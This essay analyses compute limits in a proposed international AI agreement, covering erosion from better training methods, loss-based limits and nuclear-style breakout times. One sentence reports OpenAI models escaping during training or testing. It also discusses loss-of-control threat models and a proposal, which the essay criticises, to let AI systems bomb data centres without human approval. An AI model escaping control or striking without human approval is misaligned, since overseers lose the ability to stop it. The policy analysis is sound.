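Developers use several kinds of computation to make a model, and an agreement has to say which ones count toward its compute limit. This example uses invented figures and a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP.

| Computation | FLOP | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 6 × 10²³ | 6 × 10²³ |
| Adjusting the weights in reinforcement learning | 1 × 10²³ | 7 × 10²³ |
| Fine-tuning | 0.2 × 10²³ | 7.2 × 10²³ |
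| Generating the attempts for reinforcement learning | 3 × 10²³ | 1.02 × 10²⁴ |
| Writing training text with another model | 2 × 10²³ | 1.22 × 10²⁴ |
| Training a larger "teacher" model for distillation | 5 × 10²⁴ | 6.22 × 10²⁴ |

If only pre-training counts, the model is 40% below the limit. If the attempts also count, it is slightly above the limit, and if the teacher's training counts too, it is six times above.

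Reinforcement learning can account for a large share of training compute. A comment on *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* estimates that it used almost as much compute as pre-training in xAI's Grok 4, and possibly in GPT-5. When the two use equal amounts, a rule that counts only pre-training misses half the compute.

The MIRI draft's broad definition of a training run does not mention training on text written by another model (a "teacher"), or the teacher's own training. Counting all the computation used to train the teacher would outlaw even a tiny translation model if it had learned from a large one. Leaving that computation out would let a developer pass on much of a large model's ability to another model with little further computation. Negotiators could compromise by counting only the computation used to generate the teacher's answers, but a developer may have bought those answers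 from a foreign company, or collected them from the web without knowing which model wrote them.

Models trained before the agreement need a separate rule. Scher and colleagues counted 50 to 100 models above 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. They propose banning any further training of 10²³ FLOP or more on these models. An inspector would need to know a model's training history to enforce this, because ten separate steps of 9 × 10²² FLOP would each stay below the limit.

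### The lines in law and in the MIRI draft

| Line (FLOP) | Source | What happens above it | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² | MIRI draft | Approval and monitoring | To notice new methods and worrying models |
| 10²³ | MIRI draft, for existing models | Ban on further training | To prevent large upgrades of public models |
| 10²⁴ | MIRI draft | Ban | To stay well below superintelligence |
| 10²⁵ | EU AI Act | Extra duties for the developer | To identify models that may pose systemic risk |
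| 10²⁶ | California's SB 53 | Duties such as reporting incidents | To identify frontier models |

A training-compute threshold that works well in the two laws may be a poor choice for a ban. The laws use their thresholds to decide which developers have extra duties, so a threshold that is too low causes unnecessary paperwork for some harmless models. If a ban's threshold is too low, the world loses useful models, and if it is too high, someone may train a model that nobody can control.

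The MIRI ban would start at a tenth of the European threshold and a hundredth of the Californian one. A commenter on MIRI's explanation of its thresholds expected opposition because current law does not treat models trained with so little compute as frontier models. The commenter thought political feasibility had determined the legal thresholds. MIRI replied that it had concentrated on safety.

Among models near the frontier in 2025, DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, DeepSeek-R1 about 4 × 10²⁴ and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴. A training run of 10²⁴ FLOP would have cost about a million dollars. Anthropic more recently disclosed that it trained most of its 2026 models with 10²⁶ FLOP or less.

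### Why MIRI chose 10²² and 10²⁴

MIRI wanted the world to have the most advanced AI that does not substantially increase the risk of catastrophe. It is hard to set a compute threshold that achieves this because nobody knows how much compute it takes to train a superintelligence, or a model that can do AI research by itself.

Developers can use scaling laws to predict a model's pre-training loss from its training compute. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. To set a safe compute limit this way, negotiators would have to link loss to test scores and test scores to real dangers, which is notoriously difficult. Scaling laws also depend on methods and data staying the same, but both were improving quickly.

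MIRI therefore describes its two compute thresholds as gambles. The first is a bet that nobody can train a superintelligence with 10²⁴ FLOP using the methods and data that exist when the agreement starts. The second is a bet that methods discovered later in secret would not make superintelligence possible in runs below 10²² FLOP. Inspectors would check that larger runs used only approved methods, so anyone using a forbidden discovery could avoid detection only by staying below that size.

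Existing models were another reason for caution. AI companies had begun to say they could not rule out that their models would substantially help novices with biological and chemical weapons. There were also anecdotes of AI speeding up the companies' own research, and OpenAI planned to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. MIRI did not consider the frontier models of the time dangerous in the relevant sense, but it preferred a limit below the frontier because it was so uncertain where the danger begins.

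MIRI had another reason to start with a low threshold. It expected one or two years to pass before an agreement took effect, and by then better methods would allow a run of 10²⁴ FLOP to produce a more capable model.

A higher limit is more practical to monitor, because a run of 10²⁶ FLOP on 100,000 chips is much easier to notice than one of 10²⁴ FLOP on 1,000. MIRI gave this little weight, but it did want to keep ordinary users from breaking the rules by accident. A run of 10²² FLOP would take 16 H100s about a week, which few hobbyists could afford.

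The aim also affects where the threshold is set. MIRI wants to prevent superintelligence and would in principle accept models somewhat better than today's. Someone worried about job losses might want a limit low enough that no new model ever surpasses the existing ones. MIRI also chose a limit below the frontier, but only because it does not know how far above the frontier the danger begins.

One commenter thought superintelligence might be possible with only 10²⁰ FLOP, which a single H100 could perform in about 27 hours. No inspector could enforce a limit that low. If the commenter is right, a threshold can delay superintelligence only until someone discovers how to build it with that little compute.

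### How better methods erode a fixed limit

As training methods and data improve, a fixed compute limit allows more capable models each year. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of r each year, then after t years a training run at limit T produces a model that would have taken T × rᵗ compute at the start.

Suppose the limit is 10²⁴ FLOP and the compute needed to reach a given capability falls threefold each year. After two years, a training run at the limit would match one that used 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP (3² times the limit) at the start. If the compute needed falls tenfold each year, it would match one that used 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundred times the limit.

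The threefold figure comes from Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models*, which used data on 231 models. It found that the pre-training compute needed to reach a given performance halved about every 8 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. Across that interval, a run at 10²⁴ FLOP could match the performance that took between 3.3 × 10²⁴ and 2.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP two years earlier.

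*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* notes two other estimates close to this one. Amodei guessed about fourfold a year in 2025, and *The Price of Progress* (2025) found about threefold. The agreement may be partly a coincidence, because *The Price of Progress* measures how quickly open models became cheaper to run, after allowing for cheaper hardware, and the compute needed for training could fall at a different rate. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts many tests on a single scale, gives somewhat higher estimates that are still broadly consistent with earlier work.

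MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a much higher estimate. For each level of ability, the author measured how fast the least training compute used to reach it fell among models from 2023 to 2025. The median fall was 16-fold a year, and an average weighted by the author's judgement was 60-fold. Both figures include post-training. The author expected a fall of about 20-fold over the following year, with an 80% confidence interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

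A commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* objected that this result depends on a few models, mainly Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. Their developers are widely thought to have used enormous amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so later models could easily match them with much less. The commenter expected that excluding these models would give a result similar to earlier results.

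The relevant rate depends on how negotiators choose the limit. If they test the best models trained with 10²⁴ FLOP and find them safe, they need to know how fast efficient training improves, and the lower estimates are more relevant. If they take a worrying model that used 10²⁶ FLOP and set the limit at a hundredth of that, the higher estimates become relevant, because the model may have been trained inefficiently, which would make the safety margin smaller than it looks.

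The newest evidence is harder to convert into a rate. In November 2026, OpenAI published the pre-training loss of 13 models, measured on text from its own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

This does not mean that the compute needed for a given ability is falling seven times as fast. Loss falls both when methods improve and when a developer uses more compute, and a limit on FLOP would stop progress that comes from more compute. A METR employee quoted by Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thinks efficiency gains are a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research. If so, much of that acceleration would continue under a limit on FLOP.

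The change might also be a single jump. gw (2026) notes in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI's president described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw thinks the company failed to scale up pre-training during those years, then solved the problem, applied the accumulated research and used its spare compute. If so, the new rate would be a poor forecast for 2027. But such a jump could still make a limit far too high between reviews if negotiators reviewed it only every few years.

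Low limits may erode more slowly than high ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many innovations help large runs more than small ones. In an invented example, a method makes a 10²⁰ FLOP run 1.1 times as efficient and a 10²⁵ FLOP run four times as efficient. Small experiments by Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, are consistent with this. They combined training methods and data collections from different years between 2019 and 2025, using at most 10¹⁹ FLOP per model. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. The combined gain is about 44-fold over six years, or slightly less than twofold a year.

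| Compute needed falls each year by | A run of 10²⁴ FLOP after two years matches | Limit that would allow no more than at the start |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 9 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 × 10²³ |
| 10-fold | 10²⁶ | 10²² |
| 20-fold | 4 × 10²⁶ | 2.5 × 10²¹ |
| 60-fold | 3.6 × 10²⁷ | 2.8 × 10²⁰ |

In the tenfold case, after two years the ban would have to start at 10²² FLOP, the level at which the MIRI draft only begins monitoring.

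### Computation during use

A model can also become more capable without further training if it gets more computation for each task. It can reason for longer, or make many attempts and choose the best. This doesn't count towards a limit on training because the weights don't change.

A model that uses 100 billion weights for each token needs roughly 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token, so a million tokens of reasoning take 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. A user could give the model 50,000 problems that each take a million tokens before reaching 10²² FLOP, the amount at which monitoring of training begins under the MIRI draft.

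The two kinds of erosion multiply. Suppose that using a hundred times as much computation per answer improves a model as much as training it with nine times as much compute. If better methods have also made a 10²⁴ FLOP training run equivalent to one of 9 × 10²⁴, the model could perform like one trained with 8.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP at the start. This exchange rate between answering and training is hypothetical, and the real one varies from task to task.

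It is hard to say how much of recent progress came this way. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that abilities began to improve faster around the time developers introduced reasoning models, used more inference compute and did more reinforcement learning. These changes happened within a few months of each other, so their effects are hard to separate. One of Epoch AI's four measures, a set of unusual programming tasks with only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

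Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* takes the view in its title. A commenter suggested checking this by comparing how fast the models' running costs double with how fast the length of the tasks they can complete doubles.

Extra inference costs money on every task, unlike better training methods. A company could not cheaply give it to a billion users, but a state could afford it for a few important jobs, such as AI research or a cyber-attack. An agreement could limit the computation per answer at declared data centres, but inspectors would then need records of how people use the models, and those records are more sensitive than the size of a training run.

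### One number for three aims

A compute limit is best suited to preventing loss of control, because it takes effect before the dangerous weights exist and applies to careless developers as well as malicious ones. But erosion of the limit matters a great deal for this aim, because a single dangerous training run could cause loss of control.

When the aim is to prevent misuse, a training-compute threshold misses models that are small but dangerous. A developer can distil one from a larger model, and a specialised model may need little compute to train. The problem gets worse over time as software improves. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes how, if software progress is fast enough, novices could train their own models to help with biological weapons shortly after frontier models first become able to help.

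How soon this could happen depends on how fast training becomes more efficient. Suppose it takes 10²⁶ FLOP today to train a model that can help novices. Training would have to become 10,000 times as efficient for a run of 10²² FLOP, which nobody would monitor under the MIRI draft, to produce a model that matches it. That would take about 8.4 years if efficiency grew threefold a year, 4 years at tenfold and 3.1 years at 20-fold. It could take longer if small runs benefit less from new methods, or if novices lack the data and skill. Tests before release would still be useful in the meantime, but by the end of that period an agreement could not rely on controlling a few developers.

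If the aim is to prevent a race, a limit on the compute used in each training run cannot replace a count of chips, because it does not limit total compute. A million H100s running at 40% of their peak 8-bit speed could perform about 2.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in a year, enough for 25,000 runs just below 10²⁴ FLOP. The limit still offers some reassurance, because neither side can suddenly produce a model from a run a hundred times larger than the other's.

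A second, lower threshold like the one in the MIRI draft could help with the other two aims, preventing misuse and preventing a race. The draft provides for tests of models trained between its two thresholds, which could reveal dangerous abilities that matter for misuse. Each government would also learn something about its rival's plans from the declarations. The lower threshold could not replace a duty to test every model before release.

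### Lowering the limit over time

An agreement could lower the compute limit every year to account for more efficient training methods. If efficiency triples each year, a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would fall to about 3.3 × 10²³ after one year and 1.1 × 10²³ after two. Negotiators could agree on the schedule in advance to avoid a new dispute each time.

They would first have to choose a rate of progress, and estimates range from less than twofold to 60-fold a year. If the schedule assumed threefold progress but the real rate were 20-fold, a permitted run after two years would match a run of about 4.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP at the start, about 44 times the 10²⁴ FLOP the schedule was meant to allow.

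Monitored runs could supply better figures. Scher and colleagues expect inspectors to test models trained between the two thresholds, learn how much training methods have improved, and adjust the limits accordingly. If this year's models at 10²³ FLOP perform as well as last year's at 5 × 10²³, methods have improved about fivefold at that scale. These tests would only reveal methods used in declared runs, so a state could hide its best method by using it only in secret runs.

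In the MIRI draft, the head of the technical body could change a limit immediately in an emergency, but the change would last only 30 days unless the council approved it. The United States and China could each block that approval, and either would have a reason to if its companies had just found a more efficient method.

Lower limits are also harder to enforce. The draft allows 16 H100s outside monitored sites, partly because they would take two years to perform 10²⁴ FLOP. To match threefold yearly progress, that allowance would have to fall to about 5 chips after one year and 2 after two. Scher and colleagues already expect clusters below 100 chips to be quite difficult to find, and they consider monitoring consumer computers morally undesirable even if it were possible.

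### Adding a limit on measured ability

A second trigger could depend on what a model can do, however little compute the developer used. OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a version of this in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), when the company published its figures. Pachocki wants developers to compare models by perplexity, which is another way of expressing pre-training loss. Developers would agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and would cross each limit only after reaching a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Pachocki expects transformative new abilities when OpenAI's measure, the logarithm of perplexity, falls to between about 0.68 and 0.70, but does not know what they will be.

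A limit on loss would not erode the way a compute threshold does, because loss reflects better methods as well as more compute. Developers can also measure loss during training, so inspectors could stop a run partway through, whereas many tests of useful abilities work properly only after post-training.

Loss per token is not directly comparable between companies that divide text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers the loss per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 900, but one divides it into 1,200 tokens and the other into 1,500. Their losses per token are 0.75 and 0.60, so only the second would seem to have passed a limit of 0.68. Measuring loss per character solves this, and OpenAI employees replied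 that such adjustments were not hard.

Post-training is a bigger problem for a training-compute threshold. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pre-training loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's pre-training loss changed little in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so nearly all the progress in that period came from something other than lower pre-training loss.

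Kaplan (2026) replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* with Anthropic's own loss figures, and called loss an excellent research tool that has drawbacks as a basis for limits. Lorica explains that a limit on pre-training would encourage companies to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems. Companies could also use the waiting time to find better training methods.

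A developer could also cheat. In the discussion of Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman suggested that a developer could easily make a model worse at predicting text while barely harming the abilities that matter. Davidmanheim thinks most other measures are easier to manipulate, but agrees that a developer could easily sabotage a model's performance on a known set of text. The test text would therefore have to be secret, and inspectors would have to make sure that nobody had trained on it. OpenAI's own test set, drawn from its private code, could not serve both the United States and China.

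Tests of practical abilities would also cover post-training, but they come later. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. A trigger based on such tests also requires access to the model itself, unlike a count of FLOP.

A measured limit is still a useful addition to a compute limit, because each catches things the other misses. If a run stays below 10²⁴ FLOP but its loss falls much faster than expected, inspectors have a reason to pause it and ask what changed, without having to agree on exactly how dangerous the model is.

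### Restricting the research that causes erosion

Limits on research, such as those in the MIRI draft, address the cause of the erosion directly. Scher and colleagues worry about better versions of today's methods, but also that somebody will find an alternative to deep learning, the basis of today's models, that needs far less compute. No FLOP limit that inspectors could enforce would then have much effect.

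Patel and Han's results suggest that these restrictions would have to cover data as well as algorithms, since the efficiency gain from better data was about three times as large as the gain from better algorithms in their experiments. The MIRI draft does include methods of selecting and generating data, but these are difficult to police because companies also filter and organise text for search engines and other ordinary products. Patel and Han add that data may matter less for large models, which can learn from a mixture of good and bad text.

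Of the three repairs, research limits are the hardest for another state to observe, since a better way to filter text might be a few pages of code on one person's laptop. A yearly review of the compute limit, informed by tests of declared models, would be easier to verify. Secret methods would still erode the limit somewhat, so negotiators should set the first limit low enough to allow for several years of erosion.

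## Testing a design by its breakout time

A limit on training compute helps only if other governments have time to act once someone starts to break it. Breakout time is how long a party would need, from that moment, to reach the outcome the agreement forbids. Nuclear negotiators have used this measure for years, most prominently for Iran, and some AI proposals now include it as a test of whether an agreement's design would give enough warning.

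### Iran's breakout time

For nuclear weapons, breakout time usually means the time a country would need to make enough material for one bomb. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) counts 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium as enough, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (2020). According to JINSA (2022), an American security think tank, breakout time depends on how much enriched uranium the country already has, how highly enriched it is, how many centrifuges the country can use to enrich it further, and how efficient those centrifuges are.

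Iran's breakout time was two to three months before an interim deal in 2013. Iran was running more than 10,000 centrifuges and held about 200 kilograms of uranium enriched to 20%, which takes about 90% of the work of making weapons-grade uranium. The full deal of 2015 allowed Iran 5,060 working centrifuges and 300 kilograms of uranium enriched to 3.67%. The Obama administration estimated that these limits raised the breakout time to about 12 months. JINSA thinks that if the breakout time is less than two months, the United States and its partners might struggle to detect a breakout and respond effectively.

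FPRI's *Seven Problems with John Kerry's Iranian Nuclear Clock* (2015) distinguishes nominal breakout time, which ends when a country has enough material for one bomb, from effective breakout time, which ends when it can be reasonably sure of a weapon it can use. A single untested bomb is a weak deterrent, so Iran would probably want material for several. The Arms Control Association, which favours the Iran nuclear deal, agrees that having enough material for a bomb is not the same as having a usable weapon. It mentions a leaked Israeli assessment that Iran could make the material in six months but would need about two years to build a bomb.

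Breakout time also measures capacity but not intent. By June 2020, Iran had exceeded several of the deal's limits and its breakout time had fallen to between three and six months, but the US State Department judged that Iran had not decided to build a weapon. Calculating breakout time also requires knowing the country's stock of enriched uranium. *UN Nuclear Watchdog Cannot Verify Iran's Underground Nuclear Plant* (International Business Times, November 2026) reported that the IAEA could not verify an underground enrichment plant, and that the state of 441 kilograms of uranium was in question.

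### A formula for training runs

The Iran deal combined its limits with monitoring meant to detect a secret programme quickly, as the Arms Control Association's *Appendix D* explains. An AI agreement needs the same combination. It gives enough warning if:

detection time + response time < breakout time

For a forbidden training run on chips that a state already has, the breakout time is at least:

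FLOP needed ÷ (number of chips × effective FLOP per second per chip)

An H100 running at half its peak 8-bit speed performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. Half is slightly higher than the 40% assumed in earlier examples, because a government planning for the worst should assume that a cheat would use its chips efficiently.

| H100s | Size of the run (FLOP) | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 10²⁴ | About 2 years |
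| 10,000 | 10²⁴ | 28 hours |
| 10,000 | 10²⁶ | 116 days |
| 300,000 | 10²⁶ | 4 days |

A cluster of 10,000 chips is about the smallest that satellites can reliably detect, and 300,000 chips is 1.5% of a world stock of 20 million. The MIRI draft gives a government accused of a violation 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. With 10,000 chips, the government could finish a run of 10²⁴ FLOP before it had to acknowledge the complaint, and with 300,000 it could finish one of 10²⁶ before it had to explain itself. Scher and colleagues set the deadline for an explanation at half the 10 days in the Chemical Weapons Convention, and they say it may need to be shorter still.

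The margin is larger than this suggests, because the draft sets its limit well below the level its authors expect to be dangerous. Suppose a model becomes dangerous only at 10²⁶ FLOP. A state with 10,000 chips would pass the legal limit of 10²⁴ FLOP after 28 hours, but it would need almost 115 more days to reach the dangerous level. Inspectors could detect the violation during that time.

The time needed to detect a secret run usually varies, so detection can be modeled as a chance per month. Suppose intelligence agencies have a 10% chance each month of discovering a secret run and need one month to stop it. To stop a 116-day run, they would have to discover it in the first 2.8 months, which has a probability of about 26%. The probability that they stop a two-year run is 91%.

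### The 16-chip limit

The two-year figure is one reason the MIRI draft allows sets of up to 16 H100-equivalents outside declared sites. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. MIRI calls a 730-day run unprecedented and thinks somebody might detect it.

Discovery is uncertain because a cluster of 16 chips is legal, so an inspector who found one would still have to learn what it was doing. If the monthly chance of discovery were 1% instead of 10%, the agencies in the example would stop a two-year run only about 21% of the time. MIRI admits that inspectors probably could not monitor the 16-chip limit reliably.

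A state could also secretly link a hundred legal sets into a cluster of 1,600 chips, which could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in about a week. The draft tries to prevent this by treating chips as one cluster if they share a building, work on the same job or have links between machines that add up to more than 25 gigabits per second, which is faster than an ordinary internet connection. It also forbids owners from moving chips between sites to avoid monitoring. Scher and colleagues expect the limit might have to fall to 8 chips, which would double the time a single set would need to four years but create many more clusters to find.

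Better training methods shorten the time further. If the FLOP needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, then after two years 16 chips could match the original 10²⁴ FLOP model in about 81 days instead of 730. A state that planned to cheat could therefore gain by waiting. If it started training on the first day, it would finish after 24 months. If it waited about 9 months for better methods and then trained for 11, it would finish after 20, and inspectors would have less than half as long to discover the training run.

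All these figures are nominal breakout times. They leave out the time to collect data, write the code and recover from failed attempts, which could add months for a state that had never trained a large model. They also apply only to a state that starts from nothing. Iran's stock of 20% enriched uranium saved it most of the work of making bomb material, and a state with a half-trained or stolen model could likewise skip much of the training. Suppose training a dangerous model from scratch takes 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 231 days on 10,000 H100s. A state that began with a model already three quarters trained would need only 58 days.

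### The end point for each aim

The formula gives the time to finish a training run. That is the wrong end point for misuse, because the agreement has failed once someone outside its control has a copy of the weights. A thief could copy them within minutes, and a developer could publish them the same day. No inspector could detect this, report it and get a decision from two governments in time.

An agreement against misuse therefore has to slow the copying. A slow outgoing connection can increase the copying time from minutes to about three months, which is comparable to the training times in the table. For models that developers want to publish, a waiting period between the test and the release has a similar effect.

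For loss of control, the end point comes when the run finishes or earlier, because a model can act during training or testing, as OpenAI's escaped models did in July. If a model became able to escape 60% of the way through a 116-day run, other governments would have about 70 days to stop it rather than 116, and they would not know this beforehand.

In a race, a finished model matters only if it gives a state a lead that its rival cannot quickly close. How long this takes depends on both countries' chips and on how fast factories can supply more. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models this timing for a pause between a leader and a follower that starts six months behind. At first the follower gets 81% of its progress from the leader's discoveries, but it has fewer of them left to draw on as the gap closes. If the leader halts and the follower secretly continues, catching up therefore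 takes 12 months instead of six. The leader's window to respond is those 12 months minus the time it needs to put a response into effect.

In the model, the window shrinks even if both countries obey the agreement. Computing power keeps doubling every six months during the pause, so a secret research programme that starts later would run faster. After 24 months, the follower could catch up in 5.7 months. A shorter window needs more monitoring to deter cheating, and eventually the monitoring costs more than either country gains from the agreement. In Gan's example, this happens after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 31.8 months, and doubling it makes the agreement unworkable from the start. If both countries also commit to matching safety research, and can verify it, the agreement lasts 25.5 months.

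Gan calls the calibration behind these figures illustrative, and several of its inputs come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, so the exact months deserve little trust. The general trend is more convincing. If computing power grows during a pause, a response that is fast enough in the first year may be too slow in the third. This matters for Plan A, whose pause is meant to last five years.

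Gan also found that a follower with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and that deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. China may find equal stocks of compute easiest to accept, but they would leave the United States less time to respond if China cheated.

### Secret breakout and open withdrawal

A state can break out in secret or leave the agreement openly, and a design can be strong against one but weak against the other.

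Detecting a secret breakout may use up most of the available time. That time depends on when the state hid its chips. If it has to divert new chips and build a hidden site after the agreement starts, construction adds months and gives inspectors more to notice. The available time shrinks to the training time alone if the site was already running before the first inspection. The initial search for existing chips is therefore more important than one would expect from their falling share of the world's stock.

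If a state withdraws openly, other governments know immediately, but the state can use all its declared chips. A country with 2 million H100-equivalents could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in about 14 hours if it could put them all on one run, or in less than six days with a tenth of them. Other governments would have almost no time to respond.

The MIRI draft addresses this by requiring 12 months' notice of withdrawal. During that year, the departing state would have to permanently disable its larger clusters and chipmaking equipment or send them abroad to places the agreement's council approves. Scher and colleagues say they found little precedent for such a demand. They also mention North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions. A government willing to leave an AI agreement to build superintelligence would probably not give up its chips first.

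They therefore suggest stronger options that their draft leaves out. American and Chinese officials could install mutual kill switches in each other's clusters. New chips could need regular approval from several countries to keep working, so a state's chips would stop some time after it left the agreement. These measures would reduce response time from weeks to perhaps hours. Each government would have to accept that its rival could shut down much of its economy's computing, and would have a strong reason to look for a way around the switch.

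A long notice period for withdrawal gives members time to stop one of their own from leaving to race, but it also keeps them bound by the agreed limit while an outsider catches up. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) considers a state outside the agreement that starts far behind and then acquires enough chips for a training run at that limit, which puts it roughly level with the leading members. The fastest frontier data centre so far took about 4 months to build, and the fastest planned gigawatt site will take 12. If members have to give a year's notice, an outsider could draw level while they were still bound by the limit. An emergency clause could help, but a member looking for an excuse to leave could invoke it too.

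A fixed end date creates a similar problem. Developers who were confident that governments would not renew the agreement could spend its last months buying chips, collecting data and planning their first large run, without breaking any rule. The breakout time would then be close to its minimum on the final day.

A country can also break out slowly. FPRI warned in 2015 that Iran could "creep out" by pretending to have problems at a conversion plant or delays in shipping uranium abroad. By the time other governments were sure of a violation, Iran would be well over its limit. An AI version might begin with a broken network monitor, a building closed to inspectors for repairs, and a late shipment of chips. Each could be innocent, and few governments would start a crisis over a late shipment. An agreement could guard against this by requiring the operator to switch chips off whenever monitoring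 fails, whatever the reason. The MIRI draft comes close to this by requiring operators to power chips down when the technical body cannot get enough assurance about their use.

### Destroyed, idle or working chips

Breakout time depends heavily on what the agreement does with existing chips. The table assumes a state that wants to use 300,000 H100s for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP.

| What happens to the chips | What the state must do before training | Approximate breakout time |
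|---|---|---|
| Destroyed, along with the factories | Rebuild a chip industry | A decade or more |
| Switched off | Restore power and undo any disablement | Days to months, plus 4 days |
| Limited to running approved models | Replace the slow links between chips | Days to weeks, plus 4 days |
| Training under watch | Load different code | 4 days |

The decade is Scher and colleagues' estimate, the four days come from the formula, and the times in between are rough guesses. Destroying the chips but keeping the factories would gain much less time, since the factories could soon replace 300,000 chips.

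Experience with centrifuges suggests that switching equipment off is a weak measure. During talks with Iran, the American government proposed disconnecting the extra centrifuges and storing them under IAEA monitoring. FPRI pointed out that North Korea had reversed many such measures faster than expected, and that nuclear analysts could not think of a method that would take more than six months to undo. A chip may be easier to restart than a centrifuge, because it needs only power, cooling and a network, which a well-maintained data centre already has. Removing the chips and storing them in another country would take longer to reverse.

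Limiting chips to approved models gives somewhat different protection against secret and open cheating. If inspectors stay at the site, a government that wants to train a model secretly has to defeat slow links and repeated checks of the model's answers, which may take a long time. If it expels the inspectors, it only has to install faster cables. In either case, other governments get an early warning, because the government has to change something visible before it can start training. If the site is already running permitted training, a forbidden run might look the same until someone checks the code.

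Scher and colleagues discuss the objection that their draft agreement keeps too many chips. If a country ignored the agreement, it might build superintelligence quickly and leave the others little time to stop it. Getting rid of the chips and the factories that make them would make it much easier to intervene. They decided against this because people would lose today's AI, and because they are optimistic that good verification would be enough if governments are willing to enforce the rules. They would also gather chips at declared sites, where other states can monitor them and disable them if necessary, and let the council cap yearly production so that no country can stockpile chips before leaving the agreement.

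This answer is fairly convincing for secret violations at declared sites, since inspectors there could notice a forbidden run within hours. It is less convincing if a government expels the inspectors. Under the draft, members should try sanctions and diplomacy before force, except in emergencies, but sanctions do not work in four days. In practice, every open breakout on a large declared cluster would be an emergency, so members would need to agree on their response beforehand.

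Adding chips during an agreement makes this harder. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, criticises Plan A in *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, mainly because the plan pauses software progress while computing power keeps growing, about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. Forethought uses the AI Futures Project's estimate that ten times as much compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. An explosion that would have taken a year without the plan would then take about two weeks in 2033 and perhaps a day in 2040.

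This calculation depends heavily on how much extra compute speeds up research. Gan assumes that quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace of research. With that assumption, the same year of progress would take about five weeks in 2033 and four days in 2040. Even so, a response that takes two months to organise would come too late in either year.

Plan A relies on each country being able to destroy the other's data centres. Forethought doubts that this would happen fast enough. A cheating country could copy its new weights and methods to another site just before the attack and keep its lead. It could also disable the shutdown mechanisms in its chips beforehand. Above all, the other government might not want to attack, because it would lose its own data centres in return and would probably have to destroy chip factories and robots too. If it took a few days to decide, it could be too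 late to stop the cheating country.

Forethought suggests letting reliable AI systems bomb the data centres when they detect a violation, without human approval. That might cut the response time to minutes, but it would conflict with the principle of human involvement that Trump and Xi endorsed in November. A false alarm would start an attack that nobody had chosen. A check that wrongly flags even 1% of honest cases would therefore be far too unreliable.

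An alternative is to stop building chips and factories, and let software improve slowly. Breakout time would then shrink much less from year to year. The main disadvantages are that secret projects can get hold of methods more easily than chips, and that making AI more capable by adding compute may be safer than changing how it works. Forethought is unsure which approach is better but leans towards starting with software, because governments could build more data centres later but would find it very hard to tear down ones that people had come to depend on.

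### Choosing a target

*AI Breakout Time*, an essay from September 2026, proposes that governments first choose how much warning they want and then set limits on models and chips to provide it. Most proposals start with a limit and address breakout time afterwards. The essay recommends a target of two to three years before anyone could build AI that improves itself without human help or enables attacks with biological weapons. Because the estimate could be wrong, a target of three years should ensure that the real time is at least one year, which would give slow institutions a chance to react.

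Under this approach, a stricter limit on chips could compensate for a more capable permitted model. If GPT-6 stayed in use, for instance, each organisation might be allowed half as many chips as if only older models were permitted. Governments could also destroy the weights of the most capable models, so that everyone would start from a less capable model, though one at least as capable as the best open-weight model. The essay leans towards doing this with GPT-6 and Anthropic's latest models. If someone leaked a better training method, the permitted level would fall again.

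The essay explains why this is harder than it was for uranium. Having half the uranium for a bomb doesn't make it faster to produce the other half, but a model that is 80% of the way to a dangerous level can help its developers with the remaining 20%. A small increase in the permitted level may therefore greatly shorten the breakout time.

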